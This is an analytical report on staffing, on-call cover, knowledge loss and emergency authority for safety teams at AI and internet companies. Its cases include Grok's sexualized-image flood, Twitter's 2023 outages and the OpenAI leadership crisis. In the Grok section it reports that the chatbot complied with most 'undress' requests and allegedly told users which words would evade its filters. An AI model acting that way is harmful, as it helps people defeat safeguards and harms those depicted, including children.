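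The definition of "sexualized" was broad and included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses and fluids. The researchers didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not say how many people had consented or how many originals were already sexualized. An AI tool sorted the images for this retrospective count, but people checked by eye whether a subject was clearly under 18.

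Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated 1.8 million for *The New York Times*, but they counted only images of women, over nine days, and used a conservative method. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 2% of the images it examined showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's share for children. That figure includes 18-year-olds and counts images whether or not they were sexualized. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

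xAI and X restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's dating (Conger and colleagues give 8 January), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On 14 January it added technical measures against undressing people in edited photographs. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the Grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country, but elsewhere Grok would refuse such pictures only where they were illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate app and website still allowed sexual content.

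Time to contain, counted from 29 December, was 11 days for the first partial measure and 16 for the second. At the average rate, Grok produced about 270,000 more sexualized images for each day of delay. After both measures, Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized images of people when users warned that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

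Removing images already online was also slow. The Center found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Grok had posted all of them at least a week earlier. This part of the case looks most like a failure of human review, although the Center's figure doesn't show whether anyone had reported those images.

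### Too few staff or a deliberate choice

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of what happened inside X and xAI. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. According to two of their sources, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. A few senior leaders in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour were also responsible for preventing widespread harm. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the flood of images began.

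Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, cites a different figure, reported by the technology publication *The Information*. It says the team had about six people in late 2025 and has had fewer since. Both figures could be right if the team grew towards the end of the year, or if the sources differed on who counted as a member. Either number is tiny, but the *Post*'s sources describe a team that worked on dangers such as users building cyberweapons, and X had its own safety staff for content on the network. The size of xAI's team is therefore weak evidence about how many people were available to review images.

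Even with more reviewers, X could hardly have kept up. Grok was producing about 418,000 images a day for X. At 220 cases per reviewer per day, the rate in the invented example, checking every image would have taken 1,900 people. People can judge a picture faster than a conversation, but even at twice the speed, X would have needed 950 reviewers. In May 2023, the last date for which eSafety published figures, it had 2,356 moderators for everything on the network. X's existing software was little help because it found child abuse images mostly by matching them against known ones, and these were new. The only practical remedy was to stop Grok from making the images.

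According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that instruction by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds that users spent actively talking to Grok. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

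Those warnings are the best reason to doubt that understaffing was the main cause. An understaffed team typically misses a danger or finds it too late, but here employees and users had noticed it months before the launch. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit also alleges repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, though the state's announcement does not date them. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). The January restriction is further evidence against a staff shortage, because the number of images fell at once, without any new staff, after somebody decided to limit the feature to paying users.

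Still, the small teams may have mattered in ways that are harder to measure. Two of the *Post*'s sources said that safety staff at X had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. That can happen when a company has few safety staff and no clear escalation route, and it would have slowed the response even if management had wanted to listen. In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee blames Grok's turn to explicit content partly on the dismissal of the safety team, which left almost no safety review of new models. On that account, losing staff made the looser policy possible. But the wish for a looser policy could also have led to the staff losses. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, and a manager who thinks that has little reason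 to hire people to enforce them.

The decision to loosen restrictions probably caused the flood of images, and thin staffing probably made it easier to launch the feature unprepared and slowed the cleanup. This account relies heavily on former employees, many of them anonymous, and on allegations that no court has tested. Virginia, which sued together with Oregon in November 2026, goes further and claims the weak safeguards were intentional. Its attorney general called them "not a failure but a feature", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

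The company disputes this account. X first put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*, a spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In early January the Grok account posted that "lapses in safeguards" had occurred and that fixes were under way, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. But that account is a chatbot, so its post may not have been a considered statement by xAI. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets past it, the company fixes the bug immediately. His statement about nudity doesn't contradict the Center's count, which includes children in swimwear.

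SpaceX's AI division, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits by telling Rankin that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. X's safety team added that these users had worked aggressively to get around the safeguards. Some probably did, but Virginia's investigators say that Grok itself advised users on which words to avoid, according to Claims Journal. Users also would not have needed much skill or effort to misuse a tool that complied with nine in ten "undress" requests.

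Neither xAI nor X answered the *Post*'s detailed questions about staffing. Musk described some of the departures from xAI in early 2026 as part of a reorganization to "improve speed of execution". After the crisis, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including an engineer to build models that detect abuse and a manager to handle police requests. Herald Business reported after SpaceX's stock market listing later in 2026 that the safety team had shrunk since the end of 2025.

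## On-call cover and the loss of know-how

A safety team can become too small to answer alerts at night well before it becomes too small for its daytime work. AI companies don't publish how many people share their on-call rotas, so the most useful guide comes from large internet companies. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives and explains staffing rules for the engineers who keep services such as Search and Gmail running.

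### How many people a rota needs

Google often puts two people on call at once. The primary answers urgent alerts, and the secondary picks up any the primary misses or handles less urgent work. Its engineers should spend at most a quarter of their time on call and at least half on engineering projects, which leaves up to a quarter for other operational work. If shifts last a week, a team at one site needs at least eight people to fill both slots, with each person on call one week in four. A team split between two sites needs at least six people at each. That takes twelve people in all, but sites in different time zones can each cover their own daytime, and Google wants to avoid night shifts because they harm people's health.

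An on-call rota of eight engineers has nobody to spare. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of a later book, recommends one extra engineer per site in case someone burns out or their circumstances change, which makes nine at a single site. A layoff can easily remove more than one engineer, so even nine may be too few.

Suppose a team of eight loses four people. The remaining four are each on call every other week. Google expects a response to the most urgent alerts within five minutes, so the person on call has to keep a laptop within reach and can't travel. If the original eight spent half their time on operational work, the most that Google allows, the remaining four would have to spend all of their time on it to get the same amount done.

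| People left | Share of time on call | Time left for engineering projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | None |

The table is based on a constant amount of operational work. That amount would probably grow, because the team would do fewer of the engineering projects that remove the causes of its alerts.

Google also limits each 12-hour shift to two incidents, because it finds that an incident takes six hours on average, counting the diagnosis, repair, written review and follow-up fixes. A typical day should have none. *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents per shift, or 30 hours of work in 12. Its engineers have time to stop each immediate problem but not to find the cause, so the same faults return, and some engineers leave for quieter teams. A team that has just lost half its members could begin to have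 the same problems even if the number of alerts doesn't rise.

Tired people also make worse decisions. Google warns that an engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week will be tempted to blame an external system if that system set off the first three. In abuse detection, someone who has just read three false alarms could dismiss a real threat of violence in the same way.

Google wrote these rules for outages, and nobody has published how many hours a typical safety escalation takes, so eight is only a starting point for a safety team. Some safety teams don't use a pager rota. OpenAI's round-the-clock analysts, for example, work rotating shifts, which takes more people per slot. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each analyst is scheduled for 40 hours and loses six to holidays, sickness and training, five analysts supply 170 hours. Losing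 one leaves 32 hours a week uncovered, or four eight-hour night shifts.

### Estimating who is indispensable

A full rota is little help if nobody on it understands the system that has failed. The truck factor is an attempt to count the people who do. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For every file, they gave each developer a score based on the history of changes:

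score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made, and AC is the number made by everyone else. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose one person creates a file and changes it five times, and a colleague then changes it 20 times. The creator scores 4.23, which is 71% of the colleague's 6.00, so the creator no longer counts as an author.

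The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. It was one for 45 of the projects and two for another 42, so 65% depended on one or two people. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57.

Avelino and colleagues also asked the developers whether losing those people would put their project in trouble. Developers of 62 projects gave usable replies. In 24 projects they agreed, in six they partly agreed, in 27 they disagreed, and in five they gave no clear answer. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. The truck factor estimates also depend heavily on which files the algorithm includes. The estimate for Homebrew, a program that installs other software, fell from 250 to two when the researchers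 excluded its thousands of short installation recipes.

One developer objected that the real loss is institutional memory, which no automatic method can measure unless all of a project's communication is public. This problem is probably worse for incident response than for programming, because the code doesn't show which police contact answers at weekends or why the team stopped trusting a certain alert.

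*The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that truck factor estimates depend on people understanding the code they submit, and that this assumption fails for AI-generated code. A developer who submits code written by a model gets credit as its author but may never have understood it. Companies that build such models presumably have a lot of this code.

Counting user accounts can also overstate how many people a project can rely on. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects, most of which have only one developer. It uses a simpler measure, the number of people responsible for half of a project's changes. The share of projects that depend on a single person rises from 90% to 96% after the researchers merge accounts belonging to the same developer. An AI company could similarly overestimate its emergency cover if it counted the accounts with emergency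 access rather than the people who hold them.

### Projects that lost their key developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues found in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) that 315 of 1,932 popular projects (16%) had lost everyone in their truck factor. Of those, 128 recovered by attracting at least one new key developer. About a third of these recoveries took more than a year. In 86% of them, a single newcomer or earlier contributor took over, which left the project dependent on one person again.

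The researchers also surveyed people who had taken over abandoned open-source projects. Of the 27 who described the obstacles, seven mentioned lack of time and five mentioned lack of access to the main repository, where the official code is kept. Some couldn't get access because the people who could grant it had left. Permissions are a greater obstacle inside a company, because an employee cannot make a private copy of the system that bans users, whereas an outsider can copy an open-source project and continue without permission.

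A replication with smaller projects gave bleaker results. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) found that about 90% of 36,464 projects had lost all their key developers at least once, and that only 27% of those had attracted a new one. Project size probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 16% and 90%. Nourry and colleagues appear to count a developer as gone after any year without changes, even if the project was finished. Avelino and colleagues counted back from the project's latest change, so they would not count a project as having lost its developers if everyone stopped at once.

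The studies also differ on which projects recover. Surviving projects were younger and had fewer developers in the 2019 study, but were older and had more contributors in the 2024 one. Neither result is strong evidence about private companies, which can pay for replacements. One developer told Avelino's team in 2015 that if the four key people left, the project would hire more. But an AI company that is laying off staff may not be hiring, and Google usually expects new reliability engineers to need three to nine months before they are ready for on-call work.

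### When people leave together

Training substitutes in different teams lowers the risk of losing them all, because a single decision can remove a whole team. Suppose three people can retrain a classifier and each has a 30% chance of leaving during a troubled year. The chance of losing all three is 2.7% if they decide independently, but 30% if they belong to one team that management will either keep or cut.

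Training a fourth member of that team would reduce the first figure to 0.8% but leave the second at 30%. Training someone in another department, whose job doesn't depend on the same decision, would reduce the second to 9%. So a company worried about layoffs gets more protection from training one person in another department than from training several on the same team. It should also check that this person's job is independent of the team's, since a hiring freeze, a strike or a new owner can affect both departments.

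People can also leave together without a layoff. Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count* reports that several senior employees left Twitter after 1 February 2023, when stock they had earned before the takeover vested. Anyone with access to the payroll could have known that date in advance.

### Two outages at Twitter

Twitter is the best-known case of an internet company losing much of its know-how at once. It had about 7,500 employees when Elon Musk took over in October 2022 and fewer than 2,000 by the end of February 2023, according to Jordan News' *‘Sometimes things break’*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Most of what outsiders know about its failures in early 2023 comes from unnamed employees.

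On 8 February, users trying to post saw a notice that they had reached their daily limit, even if they had posted nothing. According to Platformer, an employee had accidentally deleted data for an internal service that enforces such limits, and the team responsible for that service had left in November. By then, entire teams had left, and their work had passed to others who often knew little about it. One employee said the new teams had to become "code archaeologists" to work out what they had inherited.

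Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Prakash (2023), in *Twitter’s Wednesday outage was reportedly because an employee accidentally deleted data*, says users could not post for around 30 minutes, and some other functions stayed broken after that. Jordan News says engineers needed several hours to diagnose the problem and restore the data from a backup. Both could be right if posting returned before the full repair. The company took about 90 minutes to acknowledge the problem publicly, according to Business Insider.

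The service that failed existed to prevent spam, so the outage was also a failure of abuse controls. It failed closed, blocking ordinary users, who complained at once. If the deletion had made it fail open, spammers could have posted without limit, and with the responsible team gone, people might have taken much longer to notice.

The second outage came on 6 March. Links and images stopped working across the site, and so did many of the company's internal tools. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reports that a bad configuration change to the API caused the outage, during a project to end free access to the API. Only one site reliability engineer was working on that project. By then Twitter had fewer than 550 full-time engineers, and with few people left who knew the systems, the repair took all morning.

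The February case is fairly good evidence that the layoffs slowed the repair, but their role in the March outage is less clear. A second engineer might have caught the mistake, but some employees and Musk blamed old code that any change could break. Twitter had also closed one of its three main data centres in December. In another February outage, an engineer released a change to a large group of users, although the practice had been to try changes on a few first. Staff cuts or pressure to release features quickly may have weakened that habit.

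Twitter also appears to have had more frequent outages in early 2023, though the counts don't establish why. Sriram (2023) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks counted the March failure as Twitter's sixth major outage of the year, up from three in the same period of 2022. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain some of the rise. If three were normal and outages were independent of each other, six or more would occur about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for February, which had at least four widespread outages, compared with nine in all of 2022.

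Even so, Twitter kept running. After the first layoffs, so many users expected it to collapse that "#RIPTwitter" trended. *Why Twitter Didn’t Go Down*, by a former Twitter reliability engineer who writes as matthewtejo, explains why it didn't. The engineer had worked on the caches, which held copies of frequently requested data and served most of the site's traffic. Software replaced broken servers, spread programs across equipment so that one failure couldn't stop too many of them, and blocked maintenance that would take too many servers offline. Either of the two data centres could carry the whole site. The cache team got perhaps one urgent alert a week.

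This is good evidence that automation can keep working after the people who built it leave. But the engineer had been the cache team's only reliability engineer for four years, had designed most of the tools, and thought perhaps one or two other people knew them as well. Because the system needed little attention, its low truck factor stayed hidden as long as nothing unusual happened. Critics expected Twitter to fail sooner than it did, but the February outage is close to what they had in mind.

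A working website is also weak evidence of safety. Twitter responded more slowly to reports of abuse during the same months, according to eSafety's figures, while most users could still post and read as usual.

### Runbooks, cross-training and handovers

The easiest protection is to write down what people know before they leave. At Google, engineers usually write an entry in a playbook, or runbook, whenever they create an alert. The entry explains how serious the alert is, how to investigate it and what might fix it. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 what would soften the loss of key people, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as any other practice. A remaining developer on homebrew-cask, which had already lost its only key developer, said the project was "not in trouble" and credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach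 newcomers the rules.

But runbooks go out of date, and people tend to write them for the disasters they already have in mind. An account published by the computing association USENIX describes one team's review of recovery plans it had kept since at least 2008. Most of the plans covered only natural disasters such as earthquakes. Most services had no current instructions for rebuilding them, and people writing plans had often copied a colleague's even when it lacked whole sections. It is also easier to write down how to suspend a user's account than how to decide whether a conversation justifies suspending it. To make that decision, a substitute would need past cases with the reasons for each decision.

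Cross-training gives more people the skill to use those instructions. *On-Call* describes a new Google team in Mountain View, California, that had three months to take over three services. Four of its seven members were new hires. The team studied about two dozen topics, such as undoing a bad release and blocking unwanted traffic, and role-played recent incidents. After two months, the three more experienced members began shadowing the outgoing team's shifts. A month later they took over, with the outgoing team as backup, and the new hires joined the rota after that.

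That handover went well partly because the outgoing team was still there to teach, answer questions and take difficult cases. The team would not be there after a sudden layoff, so the training has to happen while everyone is still employed. It also has to continue, because people forget what they don't use, which is why Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter. Training can't cover everything, though. According to another USENIX article, teams large enough to fill a rota often look after several services, sometimes so different that the person on call struggles to keep them all in mind.

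Google's temporary remedies for an overloaded team are to lend it an experienced engineer or to send some of its alerts to the developers who wrote the software. Both depend on other teams having people to spare.

Handovers between shifts preserve knowledge about incidents in progress. Google's *Managing Incidents* tells the outgoing incident commander to brief the successor by phone or video, say explicitly that command has passed, and stay on the call until the successor confirms it. The team also works from a shared document that records what they know, have tried and have changed. If the commander loses their job mid-incident, the successor may get no call and have only that document.

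The document also has to be on a system that still works during an incident. For this reason, the engineers who maintain Google Docs keep their incident notes in a different product. At Twitter in March 2023, many internal tools failed together with the public site, so engineers could not have opened any runbooks stored on them.

### Paying people to stay

A company can also offer responders a bonus for staying until a certain date. In late February 2023, after cutting dozens of the engineers who kept Twitter online, Musk promised remaining staff "very significant stock and other compensation awards" on 24 March. The outage on the project with one engineer came less than three weeks before that date, so the promise couldn't restore the knowledge of people who had already left.

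Retention pay can discourage resignations, but it doesn't prevent dismissals and may have little effect on people who leave on principle. If all the bonuses fall due on the same day, they can also cause people to leave together, as the 1 February vesting date may have done. Staggered dates would avoid this. The bonuses make most sense for the few people who are the only ones able to carry out a step in the response. There seems to be no public evidence on how well such bonuses work for incident responders.

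Google compensates staff for on-call work outside office hours with money or time off, but caps this compensation at a share of salary so that nobody takes on too much. A short-handed company would be tempted to remove the cap and pay its remaining staff for more shifts. That would fill the rota for a few weeks but wear out the people the company most needs to keep.

### Drills without the key people

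A company can find out which staff it can't do without by declaring some of them unavailable for a day. Google does this in its annual Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) event. In the article *Weathering the Unexpected*, Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, says the organizers disable real systems and bar critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part.

In one drill, a simulated earthquake cut off Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The software for approving internal requests kept working, but everyone who could approve them or appoint other approvers was at headquarters. Other offices had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the drill had disabled.

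Other plans existed, but most staff couldn't find them. In one drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organizers discovered that the conference line held only 40. When a data centre had to buy diesel for a long power cut without its usual approvers, its staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

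An AI company could apply the same method to safety monitoring. It might declare everyone who maintains a classifier unavailable, send a harmless test case through it, and see whether the remaining staff can open the case, suspend the test account and find the right contact at an outside agency. At least some drills should remove a whole team, since removing one person at a time would not show what happens when several leave together. The absent people must also refuse to answer "quick questions", because their answers may supply the knowledge the drill is meant to remove.

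Drills are expensive and somewhat risky. DiRT takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Krishnan recommends starting small and having a plan to reverse each test. Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail, since breaking them would teach it nothing. An AI company could reasonably start with a tabletop discussion and test live systems only after fixing the obvious gaps.

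Even a successful drill is easier than the real event. Krishnan says one advantage of DiRT is that the right people are immediately available if a test gets out of hand. After a layoff, those people are no longer available. *Three Lies We Tell Ourselves about Disaster Recovery* (Alexander, 2026) argues that few organizations ever have to find out whether their recovery plans work in reality. It compares the plan for an oil spill in Alaska with what happened when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground. The spill was only a fifth larger than the one in the plan, but major recovery equipment took one to two weeks to arrive instead of the planned 9 to 17 hours, and the cleanup took three years instead of the planned two months.

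## Who can act during a leadership fight

A leadership fight has little effect on most of a responder's tasks. A reviewer can ban an ordinary account and an engineer can restart a server, whoever the chief executive is. The fight causes difficulty when a decision is so costly or hard to undo that responders would normally take it to someone senior.

### Decisions that need approval

Withdrawing a model stops it from doing harm, but breaks every product that customers have built on it. Cutting off a large customer may breach a contract and block thousands of innocent people who use that customer's product. A report to the police discloses private conversations and can't be taken back. Responders may also need money quickly for outside investigators or extra computing capacity. One of Google's disaster drills stalled over buying diesel without the usual approvers.

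In its guidance on security incidents, Google leaves decisions such as disabling an entire system mostly to executives. The incident commander advises them and acts alone only when the danger is extreme. Google's example is shutting off a power grid's control system to prevent a catastrophe. At an AI company, a user getting real help with a biological weapon might justify acting alone, but few cases are that clear. Otherwise, the commander has to find an executive whose decision the rest of the company will accept.

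### Powers granted in advance

A company can settle some of these questions before a crisis. The role of incident commander already gives one person authority over the response. *Incident Commander*, from PagerDuty, which sells software for on-call teams, says that even an intern can do the job with the right knowledge, and that the commander's decisions are final. At Google, the person who declares an incident either takes command or names someone else, who must explicitly accept. Teams also warn executives that responders may bypass normal processes until they have contained the problem.

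Clear command matters more when several senior people are giving orders. Google describes a fictional outage in which vice-presidents press the engineer handling it for answers and suggest irrelevant fixes, while a colleague makes a change without telling her and crashes the servers that were still working. Google's remedy is to let only the operations team change the system during an incident. The incident commander also holds every role that hasn't been assigned to someone else.

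Google declares an incident if the problem needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. A broken abuse detector might meet none of these criteria. A safety team would therefore need its own criteria, such as a credible threat to someone's life or the failure of a classifier for severe harms.

The person in command of an incident doesn't necessarily have the authority to withdraw the company's main product, so the company has to write down specific powers. GitLab, which runs a website for storing and sharing code, gives its responders a narrow power. Under its *Incident Roles*, they may return any recently changed feature flag to its previous setting "without asking for permission and without hesitation". The risk is small because that setting was in use shortly before and they can undo the change.

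An AI company could give the commander on duty similar power to make decisions that usually go to executives. No company seems to have published a list of these powers, so the entries below are suggestions.

| Decision | Power the commander could hold | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Restore the previous version or switch off the harmful feature | 12 hours, unless a deputy renews it |
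| Cutting off a large customer | Suspend only the access keys involved in the abuse | 12 hours, unless a deputy renews it |
| Telling the police or a regulator | Report an imminent threat to life | A lawyer on duty must agree first |
| Spending money | Hire investigators or buy computing capacity | A fixed sum per incident |

Executives may reasonably object that a tired engineer could cut off an important customer by mistake. The 12-hour limit on suspensions contains the damage. If a suspension loses the company $20,000 an hour, a mistaken one would lose it at most $240,000, plus some of the customer's trust. But if nobody has clear authority to renew a suspension during a leadership fight, it ends after 12 hours even if the abuse was real. The company therefore also needs deputies who can renew suspensions, and their authority shouldn't depend on which side wins.

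US government agencies plan separately for succession and delegation. According to *Continuity Operations Division*, an archived page on federal emergency planning, orders of succession let staff know who takes over when leaders are incapacitated or otherwise unavailable. The *Federal Continuity Directive* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, has a separate part on delegations of authority, which give someone specific powers.

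Orders of succession work well when an executive is ill. In April 2026, Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product and business operations, took medical leave. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), an internal memo put Greg Brockman in charge of products and divided business and operations among three other executives. But an order of succession can't settle a leadership fight, in which two people, or a board and its staff, disagree about who should be in charge. In such a fight, a delegation attached to the job of duty commander would still apply, provided that a new chief executive could end it only by revoking it openly.

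### OpenAI from 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The company named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive with immediate effect (OpenAI, 2023). She already led the research, product and safety functions, and the board expected a "seamless transition". A responder with an urgent safety case that evening therefore had a clear line of authority, perhaps a shorter one than before.

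The transition faltered that night when Brockman, who was supposed to step down as board chair but keep his job, quit. By Sunday, Murati and other executives were pressing the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to press reports collected in Oreskovic's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023). The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. He was the third chief executive in three days, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Altman and Brockman were to lead a new research unit at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

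Then about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023). The chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI for his company. Just after 10 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return. He formally got the job back only on 29 November, according to *OpenAI chaos* (Axios, 2023), so for about a week the agreed chief executive had not officially taken office.

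Someone was formally in charge throughout. But if Shear had ordered engineers to withdraw a model on 20 November, they could have obeyed, asked Murati, or waited to see whether Altman came back. Most of them had just threatened to quit unless the board that hired Shear resigned. Nothing public suggests that responders ever faced this choice, but a written delegation of authority would have let them act without taking sides.

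The threatened resignations endangered safety monitoring more than the uncertainty over who was in charge did. If 700 people had left, evenly across the company, a team of 20 would have kept about two members, far too few for a round-the-clock rota. Murati later testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

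Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, assured customers in writing that the company's products were "operational and secure" and that its engineering, support and sales teams would keep working around the clock. On the company's developer forum, a staff member posting as logankilpatrick said that engineers remained on call and were monitoring the services. One developer asked how OpenAI planned to keep operating if 75% of its staff left. Neither Lightcap's message nor the staff member's post mentioned abuse detection or the people who review flagged accounts.

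Many customers looked for alternatives anyway. Wahba cites a report in *The Information* that about 100 of them had approached Anthropic and that others had contacted Google Cloud and Cohere, another AI developer. Amazon's cloud division had set up a team to answer their questions. It isn't clear how many customers switched. If many had moved within days, some of the misuse would probably have moved too, to companies whose reviewers had no record of those accounts' past activity.

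Since the mass resignation never happened, the case can't show whether OpenAI could have kept its monitoring going with 70 people. The company did keep releasing products. On 21 November it gave free users a voice feature, which it had planned before the crisis. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Encourages Staff to Focus on Work Despite Boardroom Chaos* (2023) reports that Peter Deng, a vice-president of product, urged staff in a memo that day to "get back to shipping". Most employees were away from the office because OpenAI had given them Thanksgiving week off.

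### The outage of 21 November

ChatGPT began failing the same afternoon. OpenAI reports in its write-up that a large share of requests failed for about three and a half hours, from 1:48 to 5:21 p.m. Pacific time. At the worst point, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed, for both paying and free users.

The cause was database maintenance that made both of OpenAI's read replicas fail at once. Read replicas are copies of a database that answer lookups to reduce the load on the primary copy. These two supported a service that checks users' identities and lets OpenAI's own programs prove their identity to each other, so requests that depended on the replicas failed even where the rest of the system was working.

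Engineers tried several times to revive the replicas and to start replacements in other regions, but none of these attempts worked. They ended the outage by working with OpenAI's service provider to bring two new replicas into service in the original region. OpenAI doesn't name the provider in its write-up, but its main cloud supplier at the time was Microsoft.

Three days earlier, according to a *Forbes* report that Oreskovic cites, some investors were planning to team up with Microsoft and threaten to withhold computing resources unless the board reinstated Altman. There is no sign that anyone cut off OpenAI's computing supply or that the dispute delayed the repair. Still, responders may need help during an outage from a supplier that is taking part in the leadership fight, so it makes sense to have a contract that guarantees emergency help whoever is in charge.

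Although the outage coincided with the crisis, OpenAI attributes it to the maintenance and doesn't mention staffing. The length of the outage isn't strong evidence of a staff shortage, because the company's December 2024 outage lasted more than four hours without a leadership fight. Holiday absences or distraction might have slowed the repair a little, but no published evidence shows that they did.

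Many engineering teams stop making risky changes when few people are available to fix a mistake, and a commander could have the power to order such a freeze. OpenAI may have gone ahead with the maintenance that week because it had scheduled the work earlier or considered it routine. The company suspended similar maintenance only after the outage. It also promised to check beforehand that future maintenance had a recovery plan and to keep spare replicas running during the work.

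OpenAI also added a feature flag that lets engineers move traffic away from the replicas in stages, which gives a small team a quick remedy to try before rebuilding anything. The write-up is unclear about whether the primary also failed. It says that only the replicas were affected, but then mentions a test that confirmed why "the primary failed".

Abuse could have continued through OpenAI's API during the outage. Most ChatGPT requests were failing, but the API functions that return the model's answers were "only minimally impacted", according to OpenAI's status updates. OpenAI's reviewers might also have had trouble opening cases if their tools relied on the same identity service, which OpenAI says was used across all its systems. There seems to be no public record of how abuse detection performed that afternoon or during the rest of the leadership fight.

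### Removing access too late or too early

Responders need working logins as well as permission to act. People who are leaving may still be able to log in after they have stopped caring about the consequences. A company in turmoil has to decide quickly whose access to remove, and it can do damage by locking out responders or by leaving departing staff with access for too long.

The best-known case of a departing worker's access causing trouble happened at Twitter. On 2 November 2017, US President Donald Trump's account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error by an employee, then said a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to KQED's *Twitter Employee Blamed for Deleting President's Account* (2017).

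Bahtiyar Duysak later said he was the person who deactivated Donald Trump's Twitter account, but Twitter wouldn't confirm it. WHYY's *Man who deactivated Trump's Twitter account* reports that he was a contractor in the Trust and Safety division. Near the end of his final shift, he received a report about Trump's account and started to deactivate it. He then left the building, and the account went offline hours later. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump's Account* (2017) quotes him as saying he did nothing he "wasn't authorized to do". He called the episode a mistake and said he never thought the account would go down.

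Removing Duysak's access promptly would not have prevented this. *This Guy Says He's the Person Who Suspended Donald Trump's Twitter Account* (Rios, 2017) reports that he worked until the last hour before Twitter was due to shut off his access. He needed the power to act on accounts to finish his shift. Twitter could have let him review ordinary cases while requiring a second person to approve action against a head of state. A colleague could also have canceled the deactivation during the unexplained delay of several hours before it took effect, if the system had alerted anyone. WSVN's *Trump's brief Twitter outage prompts cheers, concerns* (2017) reports that Twitter said it had added safeguards but declined to describe them.

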